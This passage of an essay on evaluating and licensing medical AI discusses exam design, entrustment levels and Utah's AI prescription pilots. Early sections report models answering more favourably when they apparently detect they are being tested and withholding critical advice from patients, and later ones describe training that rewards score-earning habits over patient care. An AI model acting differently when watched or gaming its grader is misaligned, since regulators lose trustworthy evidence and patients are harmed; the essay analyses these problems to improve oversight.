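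There is evidence of such an effect on questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites work by Salecha and colleagues, who found that models gave more socially desirable answers as they worked through a personality test. The shift reached 1.2 standard deviations and was larger in more capable models, apparently because they had detected that they were being evaluated.

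The closest evidence in medicine comes from *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), which tested models on 60 clinical scenarios, each written both as a patient's question and as a doctor's consultation. Models shared more information with the doctor. When a model's caution conflicted with what the patient needed, the model was about 13 percentage points less likely to include a critical action in its answer to the patient than in its answer to the doctor. There was no significant difference for other actions.

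The two versions also differed in tone and in the kind of request, so the doctor's title may not have been the only cause. The models were responding to the apparent audience, not necessarily to a test. But the result matters for exams written in professional language, because a model that gives an examiner a complete answer may withhold information from a frightened person who describes the same problem in plain words.

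No published study appears to have measured whether models conduct whole consultations differently when they suspect a test. The Melbourne method would work well for this. With a company's permission, researchers could have actors pose as members of the public using its ordinary chatbot, then give the same model the same cases in an exam format. If the model did much better in the exam, its score would be a poor guide to the consultations patients get.

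## Can a score decide what a medical AI may do without supervision?

Several state medical boards have asked for doctors' milestone ratings and used them in licensing decisions. ACGME's *Use of Individual Milestones Data by External Entities for High-Stakes Decisions* (2022) raises some practical objections. For example, each specialty has its own Milestones, but states grant a general license. The larger worry is that residency programs would start to inflate the ratings.

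A committee that likes Maya already has some reason to round her 3 up to a 4, and it would have a much stronger reason if a 3 could keep her from getting a license. Once enough committees round up, the licensing board can no longer learn much from a 4. The ACGME cites Campbell's law, which holds that people will try to influence any measure that others consider important.

With AI, pressure for high scores can distort the candidate's behavior as well as the grader's marks. A developer could download the scoring criteria for MedSP1000, run thousands of practice consultations, and use an AI grader's marks to adjust the model until it scores higher. The model would learn some habits that help patients, such as always asking about their medicines, and others that only earn marks, such as ordering every test that might be on the list. This training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the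 model could learn both without the developer cheating. Students also practice for checklists, but they can't practice nearly as many times.

Organizers could publish the skills that an exam covers and keep the cases and criteria secret. But outsiders then couldn't find mistakes in the criteria, so the organizers should probably release old cases as they replace them.

### Three rules to settle in advance

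A regulator that licenses AI by exam has to choose a pass mark before it sees the results. Otherwise, a company whose AI scores 78% can argue that 75% is enough. Borderline regression calculates the pass mark from the results, but a school can still commit to the method beforehand. Utah, which lets companies test medical AI under temporary agreements, sets numerical thresholds. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's AI renews existing prescriptions, and a physician must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

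The regulator also has to decide whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Utah changed its rule on this in its agreement with Doctronic, another company whose AI renews prescriptions. At first, the AI could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 in each group of medications, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The new rule is better because the AI could have met the old one almost entirely with one kind of drug.

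However, separate minimums can fail good candidates. A good candidate with a 95% chance of meeting each of six independent standards has only a 74% chance of meeting all six. It makes sense to set separate minimums only in areas where weakness is dangerous.

Some mistakes should fail a candidate however well she does otherwise. These *critical items* should be few, and doctors should agree on them. In the MedSP1000 stroke case, GPT-5.5 lost a point for giving a dangerous drug without explaining the risks, which would be a reasonable critical item. It lost another for a starting dose that many doctors would accept, which should not be one.

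### One emergency in twenty

Suppose an AI takes an exam of 100 cases, 20 of them emergencies, with a pass mark of 70%. It passes, averaging 85% overall and 88% on the emergencies. In 19 of the emergencies, it sends the patient to the hospital. In the twentieth, a patient mentions that his chest pain has started waking him up, and the AI tells him to see his doctor next week.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
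| Average at least 70% | Pass |
| Average at least 70% on emergencies and on other cases separately | Pass |
| The same, with no missed emergencies | Fail |

The mistake hardly changes the average. If the AI scored 60% on Mr. Hall's case because it asked most of the right questions, lowering that to zero would reduce its overall score by only 0.6 points.

If a service handles 100,000 consultations a year and 2% are emergencies, an AI that misses one in twenty emergencies will miss 100 a year. If doctors checked every consultation and caught nine in ten of those misses, ten would remain. A regulator deciding whether to require supervision needs to know that difference, and the 85% score gives almost no information about it.

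But one miss in 20 is a very rough measurement, because the AI's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. An AI that misses 5% of emergencies would have a 36% chance of getting through 20 without a miss. If its developer could repeat the test with new cases, for three attempts in total, the chance of at least one test without a miss would be 74%, so a regulator should count every attempt.

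Testing with more emergencies would help, because an AI that handled 300 without a miss would probably have a true miss rate below 1%. Human actors could not easily play 300 emergencies for every candidate, but AI patients could, if they are realistic enough. If a single miss means failure, though, an excellent AI that misses only one emergency in 1,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time. The regulator has to decide whether it is worse to pass an unsafe AI or to fail a safe one, and might reasonably allow one miss in a larger exam.

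The rule also needs a limit on false alarms, since an AI could avoid missing any emergencies by sending everyone to the hospital. Some doctors should take the same exam, because doctors miss emergencies too, and a rule that no doctor could meet might keep out an AI that would be safer than the care patients get now.

### Trust in one task at a time

An AI that is unsafe at handling chest pain may be safe at renewing blood pressure pills. Medical educators can make this kind of distinction for residents by using *entrustable professional activities*, an idea Olle ten Cate developed in the Netherlands. These are tasks that a supervisor can let a trainee do alone once the trainee is competent enough. The ACGME quotes the definition, which requires that others can observe and measure both how the trainee does the task and the result.

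Ten Cate points out in *Entrustment as Assessment* that ratings of competence often don't translate directly into this kind of trust. A communication score describes Maya in general, while an *entrustment* decision is about one task, in one setting, at one level of risk. Her supervisor might let her take histories alone on a general ward but not in intensive care, or start a blood pressure pill but not a clot-dissolving drug. According to ten Cate and Taylor (2020), a full description of an activity also sets limits on what the trainee may do.

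A children's department in Beijing uses 15 of these activities, including taking a history, handing over a patient, breaking bad news and recognizing an emergency. *Exploration of validity evidence for core residency entrustable professional activities* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes the department's eight steps of supervision, shortened below. The AI examples are invented.

| Step | What the resident may do | What an AI might do |
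|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | Make recommendations that nobody uses |
| 2 | Do the task together with a supervisor | Suggest questions for a doctor to ask |
| 3 | Do it with a supervisor in the room, ready to step in | Talk to a patient while a doctor watches live |
| 4 | Do it with a supervisor close by who checks everything | Write a plan that a doctor checks in full before the patient gets it |
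| 5 | Do it with a supervisor close by who checks the main points | Write a plan in which a doctor checks only the choice of drug |
| 6 | Do it with a supervisor farther away who reviews the findings | Treat the patient, with a doctor reviewing the case later |
| 7 | Do it unsupervised | Treat the patient without a review |
| 8 | Supervise others | Check the work of residents or other AI systems |

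Google's trial of AMIE with physician oversight was at step 4, since a physician had to approve whatever AMIE wrote for the patient.

Supervisors seem to find the steps easy to use. In the Beijing study, 23 trainers rated 37 residents, and the typical form took less than two and a half minutes to complete. Differences between residents accounted for about 78.5% of the variation in ratings, far more than when emergency medicine faculty rated three residents from videos. This comparison somewhat favors the Beijing scale, because its trainers had worked with the residents they rated and those residents ranged from first-years to third-years.

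Supervisors may not judge each task separately. In the same study, the typical correlation between ratings for any two activities was 0.76, so a trainer who trusted a resident to take a history usually trusted her to break bad news as well. Extending trust from one task to another would be dangerous with an AI, whose skills can be much more uneven, so each task needs its own evidence.

Trust also depends on whether someone knows when to ask for help. A supervisor who leaves a resident alone at night relies on the resident to call if a case is beyond their ability. An AI exam could test this with cases that the AI should hand to a doctor, and give no credit if the AI guesses the right answer instead.

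*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues including ten Cate, proposes using entrustment to decide how far to rely on AI tools in the education of health professionals. Utah has applied something very similar to the treatment of patients, though it doesn't call it entrustment.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the company Nolla Health could use AI to start patients on acne treatment. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face with her phone. In 10 to 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can choose only from approved creams and other skin treatments. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

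The pilot lasts a year and has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews only a sample, along with any case that involves a side effect.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two physicians and a monthly sample of at least 10%.

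In the table above, Nolla's AI starts at step 4, moves to step 6 and ends up close to step 7, but only for mild or moderate acne. After a severe adverse event or critical failure, Nolla must report to the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss none of the *hard stops*, the rules about whom it must refuse or refer. There must also be no serious adverse events, and the state must approve each advance in writing (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*). The pilot therefore has a pass mark set in advance and critical items that the AI must get right however high its agreement rate is.

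These standards are sensible, but the first stage is too small to test them well. If the AI agrees with physicians on 95 of 100 patients, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The hard stops are a bigger problem because they may rarely come up. If two of the 100 patients are pregnant, an AI that fails to identify half of pregnant patients would still have a one in four chance of identifying both. Simulated patients would help, since a tester can include as many pregnant patients as needed. Utah does plan to have outside auditors stress-test the safeguards.

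Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether the AI is right. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals its AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If doctors usually agree with each other about nine times in ten, 99% agreement with the AI could mean that reviewers are approving whatever they see. A stricter test would have reviewers choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

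In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which it had heard about only after the launch. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps renewing a drug without a proper assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The state refused, arguing mainly that a physician still approved every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't cover the later stages, when physicians would stop doing so. The board has since set up a group that meets regularly with the state to discuss proposals.

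### Should an AI have a medical license?

Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) temporarily relaxes certain state rules for Nolla, but only for the services in its proposal. Utah has not licensed an AI, and every prescription is still issued under a physician's license.

Some researchers want to go further and have regulators treat medical AI much like human professionals. In 2018, The Regulatory Review's *Doctors or Devices?* described such a suggestion by the law professor Jane Bambauer. The idea became more pressing in 2025, when Congress was considering a bill to let AI prescribe drugs without human approval.

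In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) respond to that bill. They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, but mostly for narrow tasks, while a language model can attempt almost anything. According to CHLPI, a health law center at Harvard, a developer would get a license for its base model under their proposal. The licensing authority would set minimum scores and specify what the AI may do. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, adds that "digital boards" would handle complaints and could put an AI on probation, demand changes or revoke its license.

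Another proposal, which the researcher Bergman explains to Penn LDI, is closer to a doctor's career. The AI would first have to match the median human score on all three steps of the US licensing exam. It would then work under supervision in a particular clinic, and finally get a license for certain tasks there, renewable every year or two. The exam would exclude few leading models, since they already get nearly everything right on questions of this kind, and it no longer includes an OSCE. Most of the evidence for granting a license would therefore have to come from the supervised period.

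Software updates are a problem for both proposals because they can change an AI's behavior overnight, whereas Maya is recognizably the same doctor the day after her exam. A fix for one fault may also cause another. A license for a base model is especially hard to interpret, because two companies can give the same model different instructions and get very different consultations. It seems safer to license a particular version of a finished product. The developer could rerun the exam after each update, and the AI could return to closer supervision for a while if the change was large. Some patients would then have to wait longer for real improvements.

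*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial on the first proposal, raises two other difficulties: deciding who is responsible for the AI and finding regulators with enough expertise. Utah has run into both. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the refill program was a doctor, though the state had consulted doctors before the launch.

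Responsibility for harm is harder to settle. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable for riskier tasks, and the developer liable as the AI becomes more independent. Utah requires companies to have malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and forbids them to disclaim liability for harm. But the law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is. A state also can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, another law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs FDA review.

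Even if a medical board had clear power to revoke an AI's license, it might find that power hard to use. When a board suspends a doctor, her colleagues can see her patients, but if it suspended an AI that renews prescriptions for half a million people, someone would have to find enough doctors to take over within days.
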